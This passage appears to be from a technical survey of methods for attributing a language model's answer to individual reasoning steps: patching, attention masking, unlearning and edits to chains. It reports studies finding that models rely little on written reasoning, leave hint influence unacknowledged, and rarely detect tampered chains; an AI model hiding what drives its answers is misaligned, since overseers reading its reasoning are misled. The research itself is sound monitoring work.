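A large indirect effect shows that the chain as a whole matters, but not which step carried the influence. Suppose a hint changes both steps of a two-step chain, with no randomness and no direct effect. In each case below, the natural indirect effect is 1. The last two columns show how much of it disappears if the experimenter replaces one step with the wording it would have without the hint and lets the model write whatever follows.

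| How the steps affect the answer | Loss when S1 is restored | Loss when S2 is restored |
|---|---|---|
| Only S1 affects the answer, and S2 responds to the hint independently | 1 | 0 |
| S2 copies S1, and only S2 affects the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Each independently adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough, and each responds to the hint independently | 0 | 0 |

Crossing whole chains with prompts gives the same averages in all four cases. In the second case, there is no good way to divide the influence between the two steps, because all of it passes through both.

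Something like this could happen in the thyroid task. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model may apply different normal ranges to men and women without saying so. A chain might then call a hormone level high in one sentence and name the diagnosis in the next. The patient's sex would affect both sentences, and the second would depend on the first.

Macar and colleagues transplanted the beginnings of hinted chains and concluded that the influence can also be spread across many steps, each with a small effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a result that may have the same cause. Across 100 questions, 58% of responses to the plain prompt contained at least one step the study counted as consequential, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. The share of all steps that counted as consequential fell from 5.0% to 1.4%.

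The suggestion may have mostly bypassed the chain, or it may have acted through many steps that each had little effect. Measuring the indirect effect in the same responses would help distinguish the two. If ten steps each raised the chance of the suggested answer by four percentage points, their combined effect of 40 points would be easy to detect, but 100 rewrites per step would be too few to distinguish any single step's effect from chance.

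## Experiments that mask attention or replace internal states

Editing a step's words changes what every later token receives from that step. An experimenter with access to the model's weights can change what one token receives while the others still receive the original. This is closer to intervening on a single arrow of the causal graph, although with most methods the step can still have an influence through some other route.

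### Replacing states

Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, saves its internal states, and then repeats one run with some of the states from the other. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) applied this to Gemma-2-27B with prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," which the model had to complete with the capital of the last city's country. The researchers took the output of two attention heads from a run about universities and telephone codes in a different country and inserted it into a run about cities and capitals. The other country's capital then became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time. The country was an intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's written output, so no edit to a written chain could have isolated it.

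Replacing a step's states at one layer changes everything the network computes from them. Later tokens receive the new states in the layers above and the original states in the layers below. The change can then spread through any text the model writes afterwards, so patching usually measures a total effect of the chosen states.

The results also depend on which token position is patched. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) warns that patching a single token can miss the role of the segment around it. Its method patches every token in the chain and averages the results by part of speech. This reduces noise, but the averages can't be used to credit any particular step.

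### Following one path

Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced, measures a single connection between two parts of a network. To find how one attention head (the sender) affects a later component (the receiver), the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Repeat the original run with the sender's output from the other prompt, keep all other heads at their original outputs, and save what the receiver computes.
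3. Repeat the original run again, changing only the receiver to its saved value, and measure the change in the model's output.

Fixing the other heads blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. Routes through the feedforward parts of the layers stay open because the network recomputes those parts, so a "direct" route can pass through them but not through another attention head.

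Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They illustrate it with a network of two layers, each of which adds its output to its input:

A = x + f₀(x)

Y = A + f₁(A)

The input reaches the output through neither function, through either one, or through both. The researchers give each of these four paths its own copy of the input:

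Y = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

Only the path through both functions uses x₃. Suppose f₀(x) = x and f₁(A) = A². Changing x from 1 to 2 everywhere raises Y from 6 to 20, while changing only x₃ raises it from 6 to 11. The effect along the path through both functions is therefore 5, compared with a total effect of 14.

A is a recanting witness here because it has the value 2 along the path to the output and 3 along the path to f₁. This causes no difficulty, as under greedy decoding, because the network makes no random draws. The same is true of a whole reasoning chain as long as its words stay fixed.

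Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used the method to test an existing explanation that a small model continues repeated phrases through heads in two layers working together. The paths in the simplest version of this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of what the relevant heads contributed to the model's predictions. Adding more paths raised this to 48.6%, which shows that a plausible explanation of a route can leave out much of the effect.

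### What a mask leaves open

In attention masking, the experimenter sets a later token's attention scores for some earlier tokens to minus infinity, so those earlier tokens have no weight in the later token's attention. In the table, S is a step, T is the text after it, and Z is a later token.

| Intervention | What Z receives directly from S | States at T | Words of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask S at Z only | Nothing | Original | Original |
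| Mask S at every later token | Nothing | Recomputed without S | Original |
| Replace S's states and keep T's states | Replacement | Original | Original |
| Replace S's states and keep T's words | Replacement | Recomputed | Original |
| Replace S's states and let the model write T | Replacement | Recomputed | Rewritten |

Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to a sentence. Blocking only the answer token changes much less. Suppose a chain contains "x = 7" and then "so x + 1 = 8". Preventing the answer token from attending to "x = 7" may have no effect, because the second statement contains the result and its internal states already include information about the 7.

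Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, masks earlier text at single tokens. The model writes a chain by greedy decoding, and the method divides it into chunks of 16 tokens. It then picks eight "pivots", which are tokens where the model is uncertain or its predictions shift. The score for choosing them is

H + (1 − m) + 0.5·J

where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, m is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and J measures how much the predictions differ before and after the token.

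At each pivot, Chang blocks attention to one earlier chunk in every layer and head, without changing the text. This changes the log probabilities of the possible next tokens. The method measures how far they move along a fixed direction, which runs from the log probabilities at the first pivot to those at the last. Chunk i receives the score

DRTC(i) = Σₖ uₖ · wₖᵢ · δₖᵢ

where δ is the movement along that direction, u is the weight of the pivot, and w gives less weight to chunks that do little to support the pivot's most probable token.

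Across four small reasoning models and 24 mathematics problems, the top 5% of chunks accounted for roughly 23% to 28% of the total absolute score. In a problem about polynomials, the highest-scoring chunk was about irrational roots coming in pairs, which is the key to the solution. But the chunk with the second-largest score in absolute value, which was negative, was the opening "Okay, let me try to tackle this problem."

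In a larger test, Chang compared spans that the method had linked to pivots with random spans of the same length. Masking the linked spans had the larger effect in 355 of 500 problems. Distance from the pivot may explain some of this difference, because chunks next to a pivot had two to three times the average influence of distant ones, and the random spans were matched for length but not distance.

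Chang states that the mask does not remove information that earlier states have already absorbed, so a chunk that shaped all the later reasoning can score close to zero. This may partly explain why the masking scores had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with scores from activation patching, which can change what intermediate tokens absorb. The masking scores correlated better with those from a gradient-based method, at 0.53.

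The fixed direction also makes the scores hard to interpret, because it partly reflects which words happened to come next at two places in the chain. A positive score does not mean that a chunk supports the answer. Chang separately tested how the scores relate to the answer by slightly distorting chunks. In 74% of 19 stable cases, distorting the top-ranked chunk lowered the probability of the correct answer more than distorting a random chunk from a similar position. The rankings also depend on the number of pivots. Using four instead of eight produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.34 with the original.

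Tokens that contain no reasoning can also carry influence. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models stories about moral conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A keyword-assisted search found that Gemma explicitly acknowledged the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses.

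Im and colleagues kept each response's words fixed and compared the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. They then replaced the internal states at the question and at filler tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, with states from the other prompt. They found that these states carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. Editing the meaningful sentences one at a time would not detect this part.

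### Whether written steps are load-bearing

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested single written steps with their lookup puzzles. Each prompt listed the facts and asked the model to do two to six lookups and write each result as a numbered step. There were 50 puzzles of each length. For every step, the researchers made a version of the puzzle with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name. The original puzzle contained the facts needed to continue from that name, so the researchers knew in advance which answer should follow.

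The test then had three parts:

1. The model solves the altered puzzle, and the experimenter saves its states at the new name.
2. The experimenter reruns the original chain up to the end of the same step, replacing the states at the original name in one layer with the saved ones.
3. The model continues by greedy decoding, and the step counts as load-bearing if the model gives the predicted answer.

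This criterion is stricter than a fall in accuracy, which could mean only that the replacement had disrupted the model. The researchers used only puzzles that each model had originally solved in the right format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Intervention | Runs that gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Replace the step's states at layer 4 | 78.3% |
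| Replace the step's states at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Replace states at a random position, layer 8 | 11.3% |
| Replace the states of the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Replace states after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the name in the step's text | 88.2% |

The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, which suggests that later tokens take the name from the lower and middle layers. The researchers treat the 83% for the prompt's fact as a ceiling and report that the written steps reach about 96% of it, but the written steps' 76.9% is about 93% of 83%.

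On the same steps, text editing succeeded 11.4 percentage points more often than patching at layer 8. There were 111 cases where only the text edit worked and 14 where only the patch did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps.

The difference is clear, but that conclusion holds only if the two tests measure the same effect. Editing the text changes the name in every layer, while patching at layer 8 leaves the original name in the lower layers, where later tokens can still attend to it. The model then has two conflicting names and may use the old one. Replacing the input to the first layer instead would be equivalent to editing the text, provided both names had the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the patch would cover only part of the name.

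The supposed ceiling of 83% also suggests a limit of patching. Text editing succeeded more often than that, so 83% can't be the most that an answer could depend on a step. An internal shortcut around the written step wouldn't easily explain the gap, because it should protect the answer from both interventions.

The researchers worry that after a text edit, the model may simply reread its altered transcript. But rereading a step is one way of depending on it, and the way that matters most to someone monitoring the text. The text edit measures the total effect of the step's words, while the patch keeps those words the same and measures the total effect of the step's states above a certain layer. The patch can therefore show a smaller effect without the text edit's result being an overstatement. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that the tests differ in what the model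 sees.

The gap between the tests narrowed from 20.2 points for puzzles with two lookups to 6.6 points for those with six. Qwen3-4B's patching result stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. Qwen3-1.7B's averaged 54.8%, falling from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Its text-editing result was 9 to 19 points higher at every length, so it must also have fallen below 50% with six lookups. The patching method therefore can't fully explain the decline. Some of it may come from mistakes in later lookups, because a model that follows the replaced name but then makes an error also misses the predicted answer.

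### When the steps are vectors

Some models reason in hidden states without writing words. Coconut feeds the network's final hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token. CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of a version that reasons in text. If the hidden steps involve no random draws, an experimenter can compute the effect along any path without choosing a coupling.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied Coconut and CODI models with six hidden steps. They set one step to zero, let the network recompute the later steps, and recorded how often the answer changed. This measures the step's total effect relative to a vector of zeros. On GSM8K, roughly 10% to 20% of answers changed for several models, and sometimes more. On commonsense questions, mostly fewer than 10% changed. Answers were more sensitive in Coconut than in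 CODI, and less sensitive in stronger models. A vector of zeros is an unnatural input, but five other replacements gave a similar pattern across the steps.

The researchers also stopped the reasoning early. On commonsense questions, the models reached a correct answer to most of the problems they could solve within the first few steps, while on GSM8K the number of solved problems often kept growing until the sixth. The measure counts a problem as solved if any stopping point so far has given the right answer, even if a later one gives a wrong answer, so the count can't fall as steps are added. It can also rise by chance, since six independent random guesses at a question with five options would include the right answer 74% of the time.

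To map the influence between steps, Li and colleagues changed step t, stopped the reasoning at a later step s, and measured how much the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens had shifted. They drew an arrow from each step to the later step with the largest shift. In written chains, the arrows mostly linked neighbouring steps, while hidden chains had many "skip connections" that jumped over steps.

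These arrows represent total effects, so they don't show that influence bypassed the steps in between. Suppose step 1 affects step 3 only through step 2. If the shift is 0.1 when the experimenter stops at step 2 and 0.5 at step 3, the map shows an arrow from 1 to 3 and none from 1 to 2. The comparison with written chains is also uneven. A hidden step is a single vector, but the researchers represented a written step by the state at its last token, so the intervention left the states of the step's other tokens unchanged.

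Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, asked which stored states carry an intermediate value. In one of their problems, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red balls, which leaves her with 5 red balls and 13 in total. A second problem leaves her with 11 red balls. If an experimenter replaces the states that carry the red-ball count in the first problem with those from the second, the model should answer 11 + 8 = 19.

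In a CODI model based on GPT-2, replacing the cached values of the hidden steps produced the predicted answer almost every time. Replacing only the keys or only the current hidden state worked much less well. Replacing the values from the last step alone succeeded in 20.3% of cases, while replacing those from the last three or more steps succeeded in at least 98.4%. The number seems to be spread over several steps, so it is difficult to credit any one of them. Normal runs also depended on these states. When the researchers replaced the late-layer values with values from an unrelated problem, the model's original answer remained its top answer in only 21.1% of cases.

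Models with about 1 billion parameters gave a similar result on arithmetic. But in several models with 8 billion parameters, replacing the cached states of the hidden steps never produced the predicted answer, while replacing those of the prompt nearly always did. The prompt's states were already sufficient before the first hidden step. The models may have worked out the answer by then or returned to the prompt's numbers later.

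Ding and colleagues also trained three new CODI models of the original kind. All three were accurate, but replacing the values in the layers that had worked best before succeeded in only 4.9% to 13.8% of cases. A map of where one model stores intermediate results may not apply to another model, even one trained in the same way.

### Removing a step from the weights

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) change the model's weights. After the model writes a chain, they briefly train it to make one sentence of that chain less likely, adjusting only some of the feedforward weights. They then ask the altered model for an answer without a chain. If the answer changes, they count the sentence as faithful to the knowledge stored in the weights. They repeat this for each sentence, starting from the original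 model every time.

In the notation of structural causal models, this changes the functions and leaves the value of S1 unchanged. The altered model answers without the step in its context, so the arrow from S1 to Y does not affect the result. The test measures whether the knowledge expressed in a sentence also supports the answer the model gives without first writing anything. A sentence can therefore pass even if its words had no effect in the original run. A written sum that the answer did depend on can fail, because the model may be able to use the number only after writing it down.

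Zaman and Srivastava note that the method applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. This excludes questions where writing the chain changed the answer, which are often the most interesting ones for assigning credit to individual steps.

In tests on four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, training a model to remove the knowledge in a step often changed its answer. General knowledge scores stayed almost the same, as did 94.8% to 99.5% of answers to other questions from the same set. If the answer to the target question doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the step may not have mattered.

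Tutek and colleagues call a chain faithful if at least one of its steps changes the answer when removed on its own. They describe their rate of faithful chains as a lower bound, assuming that each change in the answer came from removing the intended knowledge. Side effects of the removal could make the rate too high. If each removal had a 4% chance of changing the answer by accident, independently of the others, a five-step chain would be called faithful by accident 18% of the time.

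### Audits of bypassed steps

*Bypassing the Rationale* replaces the states at the chain's positions one layer at a time, using states from a run without a chain, and records the fall D in the log probability of a reference answer. It then does the same at random positions outside the chain. The index is

(D_chain − D_random) / (D_chain + D_random)

with negative results set to zero. On 20 yes-or-no questions, the average over layers was 0.123 for the highest-scoring model, 0.007 for Phi-4 and 0.000 for Qwen3-4B. The paper describes scores near zero as a "bypass", in which the model produces plausible reasoning but relies on it very little.

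Qwen3-4B is also the model whose answers depended on 77% of the written steps in the lookup puzzles, but both the tasks and the measures differ. The index is zero whenever random positions matter as much as the chain, even if both matter a great deal. It can also be low because the necessary information from the chain reached the answer's position in an earlier layer, as the paper warns. The models also did not write these chains, which consisted of facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset. For a second set of questions, about common misconceptions, the "chain" was only the phrase "Let's think step by step". The near-zero scores on those questions are not evidence about whether models bypass their reasoning, because the chain contained none.

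*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested structured reasoning steps by editing their text. Models filled in a structure, such as a checklist, query or program trace, before giving a decision. A fixed rule linked the two, such as adding up the items on a marking sheet to get a grade, so each edit had one correct consequence. Across 12 models and four tasks, the study measured how often the decision matched the model's own structure, and how often it matched both before and after an edit. On three of the tasks, the second rate was 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average.

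Some of that gap comes from errors in applying the rule rather than from ignored edits. A model that applies the rule correctly 80% of the time, independently before and after the edit, would succeed both times in 64% of cases, leaving a gap of 16 points even if it never ignored an edit. On chemistry grading, Qwen3-32B's decision matched its own marking sheet in 85% of cases and the edited one in 86%, yet the reported gap was 10 points.

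The evidence of bypassing is stronger for program traces. The largest model's answer matched its own trace in 74% of cases but the edited trace in only 17%. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the true output without the trace. This is sensible behavior, but it means that editing the trace will usually fail to control the output.

Somov and colleagues then had models pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases. In this setup, the original input can't directly affect the decision, because the tool receives only what the model passes to it. The model still has to copy the edited structure correctly, and some small models often failed to. Telling models more firmly to trust the structure had inconsistent results. Qwen3-8B's rate of success both before and after edits rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading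 but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

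## Redundant steps and models that react to the test

An experiment can measure an identified effect correctly and still give the wrong impression of what a step did. If two steps each contain what the model needs, changing either one alone has no effect, even though the answer depends on at least one of them. If an edit makes the chain contradict itself, the model may stop using a step it would otherwise have relied on.

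### Backups and duplicates

Suppose S1 and S2 both state that x = 7, and the model needs only one of them. Deleting one step at a time gives neither any credit, as in the earlier example with three copies of a value. Better access to the model doesn't help, because deleting either step alone really has no effect on the answer.

The theory of actual causation, which is about what caused a particular outcome, has a well-known example of a similar problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so the outcome doesn't depend on her throw, yet most people would say she broke it.

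A definition that goes back to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deals with this case. In the modified version that Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, use, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if

- both of them happened,
- the outcome would not have happened without the event, provided that some chosen set of other variables keep the values they actually had, and
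- no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is an actual cause.

A chain works the same way if the model would replace a missing step. Suppose only S1 states that x = 7, but without S1 the model would work out x in S2. If the experimenter deletes S1 and lets the model rewrite S2, the model still reaches the same answer, but it doesn't if the experimenter keeps the original S2, which never mentions x. Keeping the later text reveals the effect of S1, just as holding Billy's miss fixed reveals the effect of Suzy's throw.

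Holding a backup fixed doesn't help with duplicates. If both steps stated the value, S2 still contains it when S1 is gone.

| | Loss when S1 goes and the model rewrites S2 | Loss when S1 goes and S2 keeps its words | Loss when both go | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 would supply the value only if S1 were missing | 0 | 1 | 1 | S1 |
| Both steps state the value | 0 | 0 | 1 | The pair, with each step a part of it |

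Whether duplicate steps count as causes can change if the graph includes internal states. For example, the answer token may read the value from S2 and use S1 only if S2 lacks it. If we hold fixed that it read nothing from S1, S2 is an actual cause on its own.

Woydt and colleagues give an algorithm that finds every actual cause of an outcome by working backward through the equations. They show it is practical for random networks of up to 15 yes-or-no variables, but the computation it needs can grow exponentially. Many reasoning chains have around 100 sentences, and nobody can run a language model backward to list all the texts that would have led to a given answer.

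### How often a single change does nothing

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, changed one step at a time in chains from five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, leaving the rest of each chain intact. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its internal states with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected how often the model reached the right answer. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

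Redundancy is plausible, but later steps that build on the changed one would produce the same result, as "24 − 10 = 14" did in the earlier arithmetic example. A paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged even when the step is essential.

Removing steps in groups gives stronger evidence. Nikankin and colleagues first took out steps that simply stated the right answer, then kept the shortest beginning of each chain that reliably led to it. They then removed more steps for as long as the model still gave the right answer. When they used the model's gradients to choose the order of removal, the remaining steps averaged 18% to 31% of that beginning, depending on the model and the problems. A random order left 22% to 33%, and an order chosen by another language model left 31% to 43%.

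If only one small set of steps could support the answer, removing steps in any order should leave that set. The differences suggest that many chains contain several such sets, though random variation in the sampled answers may also contribute. In the example with two copies of x = 7, this procedure deletes whichever copy it tries first and then has to keep the other, so the order of removal can determine whether a step ends up in the essential set.

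### Removing a component and restoring it

An experimenter can see redundancy more clearly by also testing a step in a chain that lacks its backup. Removing one copy of x = 7 from the full chain changes nothing, but adding one copy to a chain with neither makes the answer right. The interaction is the first effect minus the second. Here it is −1, because each copy makes the other unnecessary. It was 0.18 in the persuasive-sentence example, where the hint and the sentence strengthened each other.

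*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, one of them twice, with the name that appears only once. The researchers measured how much each head widened the gap in score between the right and wrong names. Restoring one head alone in a run on an altered prompt widened the gap by 2.58, but removing that head from a normal run narrowed it by only 0.29. The head ranked first by restoration and twelfth by removal.

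Restoration has the opposite weakness, because it misses heads that work only in combination with others. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name were all in the top 26 when heads were ranked by removal, but only one of them was when heads were ranked by restoration.

Even with both numbers, an experimenter can't tell which head backs up which. Three of four heads that earlier work had classed as backups had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. Another head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the researchers removed the main heads. They could only detect this increase by removing that head and the main heads together.

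### Averaging over fixed backups

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply the idea of holding backups fixed to whole models. Let a be the original prompt and b an altered one. They give a set of components M the values from b, hold a set of later components W at the values from a, and measure

Y(a) − Y(a, M(b), W(a))

Nobody knows in advance which components are backups, so the method averages this measurement over many choices of M and W. In the GPT-2 task, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the main heads 0.14 when nothing was fixed. With averaging, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

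Testing every combination of heads would take too long, so the JuntaLearner method learns which sets to test. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them, then ranks the heads. The next table gives average scores over three models and five tasks. Higher scores are better, and small sets of heads count most toward the score.

| Method | Performance lost when the top heads go | Performance the top heads keep on their own | Loss on the task minus loss on other tasks |
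|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Removing one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did about as well as removing heads one at a time. The scores in the first row make the method look better than it is, because the researchers picked each setting for its high score. On the largest model, though, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head.

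Testing sets instead of single heads improved all three scores in every model. Fixing the backups did much less. Fixing all eligible later heads lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, while on Qwen3-1.7B it improved the third score and lowered the other two. This may be because a head can act through a later head, and fixing the later head hides that effect. The first score also leaves backups free to take over, so it penalises a ranking that puts a main head with a good backup first. That suits someone who wants to disable a behaviour, but it doesn't test which heads normally produce it.

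A version for written chains could keep a random selection of later sentences and have the model rewrite the others. This would find steps the model would otherwise replace. But the new sentences might contradict the ones that were kept, and models can respond to contradictions by changing what they rely on.

### Additions with one wrong number

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B adds two three-digit numbers. They wrote 256 chains in a fixed format close to the model's own. For 123 + 456, such a chain would add 400 to get 523, then 50 to get 573, then 6 to get 579, and state the sum twice more before the answer.

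Kang and colleagues changed one number in the chain and checked whether the next number the model wrote followed from it. Averaged across five steps, it did 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number in about half of cases and otherwise gave the original. Kang and colleagues conclude that when it gave the original, the model had worked out the answer independently of the chain. But the last addition was still in the text, so the model could have redone it instead.

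Each subtotal appears twice, once as a result and once at the start of the next addition. Changing the copies separately and together shows how much they back each other up:

| Copy of the first subtotal changed | Next subtotal followed the change |
|---|---|
| First | 9.4% |
| Second | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

Similarly, changing only the last statement of the sum never changed the answer, while changing the last two changed it 99.2% of the time. The copies are redundant, but they also contradict each other when only one is altered. Kang and colleagues suggest that when the copies disagree, the model usually uses the two numbers in the question instead.

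When the model could continue freely after an error, it often pointed the error out. Of 60 continuations read and classified, 44 explicitly corrected the mistake and 2 carried it through to the answer. Another 6 added a spurious step that led back to the right sum, and 8 gave the right sum despite the wrong working.

### Attention before and after an edit

Kang and colleagues then looked for a reaction inside the network, focusing on the second addition. They left the subtotal's text unchanged but replaced its internal state at one layer with a state from a different problem. The model mostly gave the altered result when the replacement was in layers 5 to 19, and the original result when it was earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers detect a mismatch, which leads the model to draw on other parts of the text, and that a replacement in the middle layers avoids this check.

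Another explanation is possible. The altered subtotal was correct in the problem that supplied the state, and by the middle layers the state may already have contained information about that problem's next subtotal, which is the result the experiment counted as a success.

The next experiment tested the role of attention more directly. An attention pattern specifies how much each token draws on each earlier one. The researchers recorded patterns from 20 other additions, with and without an edit, and imposed them on the 256 edited chains.

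| Attention pattern | Runs that gave the altered result |
|---|---|
| Free to adapt to the edit | 21.1% |
| From unedited chains | 73.3% |
| From edited chains | 14.7% |

The last row shows that imposing a pattern from another problem doesn't raise the rate by itself. The model therefore seems to attend differently when a number is wrong, and this shift protects the original result. Patterns from unedited chains generally raised the rate at other steps too, but lowered it where the model restates the sum.

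The 73.3% shows that the edit changed what the model relied on. But it too comes from an artificial run, which combined an altered number with attention from a different problem, so it doesn't give the exact size of the step's usual effect.

Kang and colleagues also subtracted a direction in the internal states that earlier work had linked to backtracking. This raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random directions of similar size had no meaningful effect. They call the result inconclusive because the average difference between edited and unedited states was nearly unrelated to that direction.

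Three-digit addition is easy enough that the model may not need its reasoning chain. Jia and Mu found that models were more likely to follow altered steps on harder tasks, so this kind of reaction may be weaker on those tasks. Kang and colleagues expect the reaction to persist because each step of a hard problem can still be easy.

A model can react to an error without recognising that somebody has tampered with its chain. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open-weight models by telling them that their chains might have been modified, then asking whether they had been. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not significant, even when half the chain was missing. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

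When Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of change to look for, the models located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They located deletions and paraphrases less than 10% of the time. So the main concern for these experiments is conspicuous or contradictory text, rather than models that know they are being tested.

### What the measured effect describes

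An edit doesn't change the model's weights, so the function from text to answer stays the same. But the effect of changing a number depends on whether the rest of the text is consistent with the change. Editing one copy of the subtotal and editing both are therefore valid measurements of different effects. Changing only the second copy has an effect of 21.1%, which measures what happens when that copy is wrong and everything else is right. The effect rises to 100% when both copies are changed, which measures how much the next result depends on the subtotal as a whole.

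The difficulty is greater for effects along a single route. Isolating H → S1 → Y means replacing the first step but keeping a second step written to follow the old one, so the two can contradict each other. In the earlier example where this effect was between 0.3 and 0.7, all of it came from runs in which the two steps disagreed, which never happens in an ordinary run. The calculation is correct for the altered run, but it doesn't describe how the hint normally affects the answer.

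Edge-consistent effects are less exposed to this problem because each step appears in only one version, but they don't avoid it entirely. For example, a chain written for a prompt with a hint may cite a professor's opinion, which would look odd after a prompt that mentions no professor.

Replacing internal states raises a similar objection, because it can put a network in states it doesn't normally reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with states that fill a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. The paper also reports that three common methods for changing internal states produced states unlike the network's normal ones.

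Such a state is harmless if it differs only in ways that the later layers ignore. In other cases it can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and still produce the output the researcher predicted. A successful prediction is then weak evidence about the usual pathway.

### Edits closer to normal

One response is to use only replacement steps that the model might have written itself. Macar and colleagues found that such edits had much larger effects than handwritten ones in two decision-making scenarios. But some steps have almost no natural alternatives. If a model wrote a particular wrong subtotal once in 10,000 runs, collecting 100 examples would take about a million runs. A natural replacement can also contradict later text if the experimenter keeps what the model wrote after the original step.

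Nikankin and colleagues build a similar requirement into their removal procedure. They score a shortened chain by the probability the model assigns to it, on a scale where the full chain scores 1 and stating the answer immediately scores 0. They normally require a score of at least 0.8. A stricter requirement can make dispensable steps look necessary. Raising the threshold to 0.99 left more steps in place, including some that weren't essential to the answer and stayed only because removing them would have made the text too improbable.

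Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps altered internal states close to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced divergence from normal states without making the intervention less accurate. They present it as a first step. The penalty works with methods that learn where a network stores a variable, so it doesn't help with edits to the text.

Experimenters can also choose two prompts that are more alike. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is limited by how much the change of prompt alters each of them. When the altered prompt only swapped the names, removal and restoration ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 when it used three different names. But with the smaller change, four heads that help detect repetition dropped out of the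 top 26 by removal, including one that had ranked second. Both prompts now contained a repeated name, so comparing them could no longer show what those heads do.

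## Crediting the steps of an agent's plan

Besides writing text, a language-model agent runs commands, searches databases and sends messages. It alternates between actions, which the model samples like any other text, and results, which come from a tool, a person or another agent. The causal graph therefore needs a new kind of variable for the state of the world, most of which the agent never sees.

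An action can affect later steps in two ways. It stays in the record of the run, which the model reads at every later step, and it changes the world, which determines later results and usually the outcome. If an agent deletes a file by mistake, an experimenter can remove the command from the record but leave the file deleted, or restore the file but leave the command in the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that editing only the record measures a controlled direct effect of what the agent reads. To measure the total effect, the experimenter has to restart the run from a point before the deletion.

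An agent's earlier steps can greatly affect its later success by changing the environment it works in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in one repository. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the experimenters reset the repository to a correct state each time, and 36.5% when each fix started from the agents' own earlier work. In another experiment they cite, models corrected a wrong claim from their own reasoning more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when researchers presented the same words as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The source of a message can therefore have an effect separate from its content.

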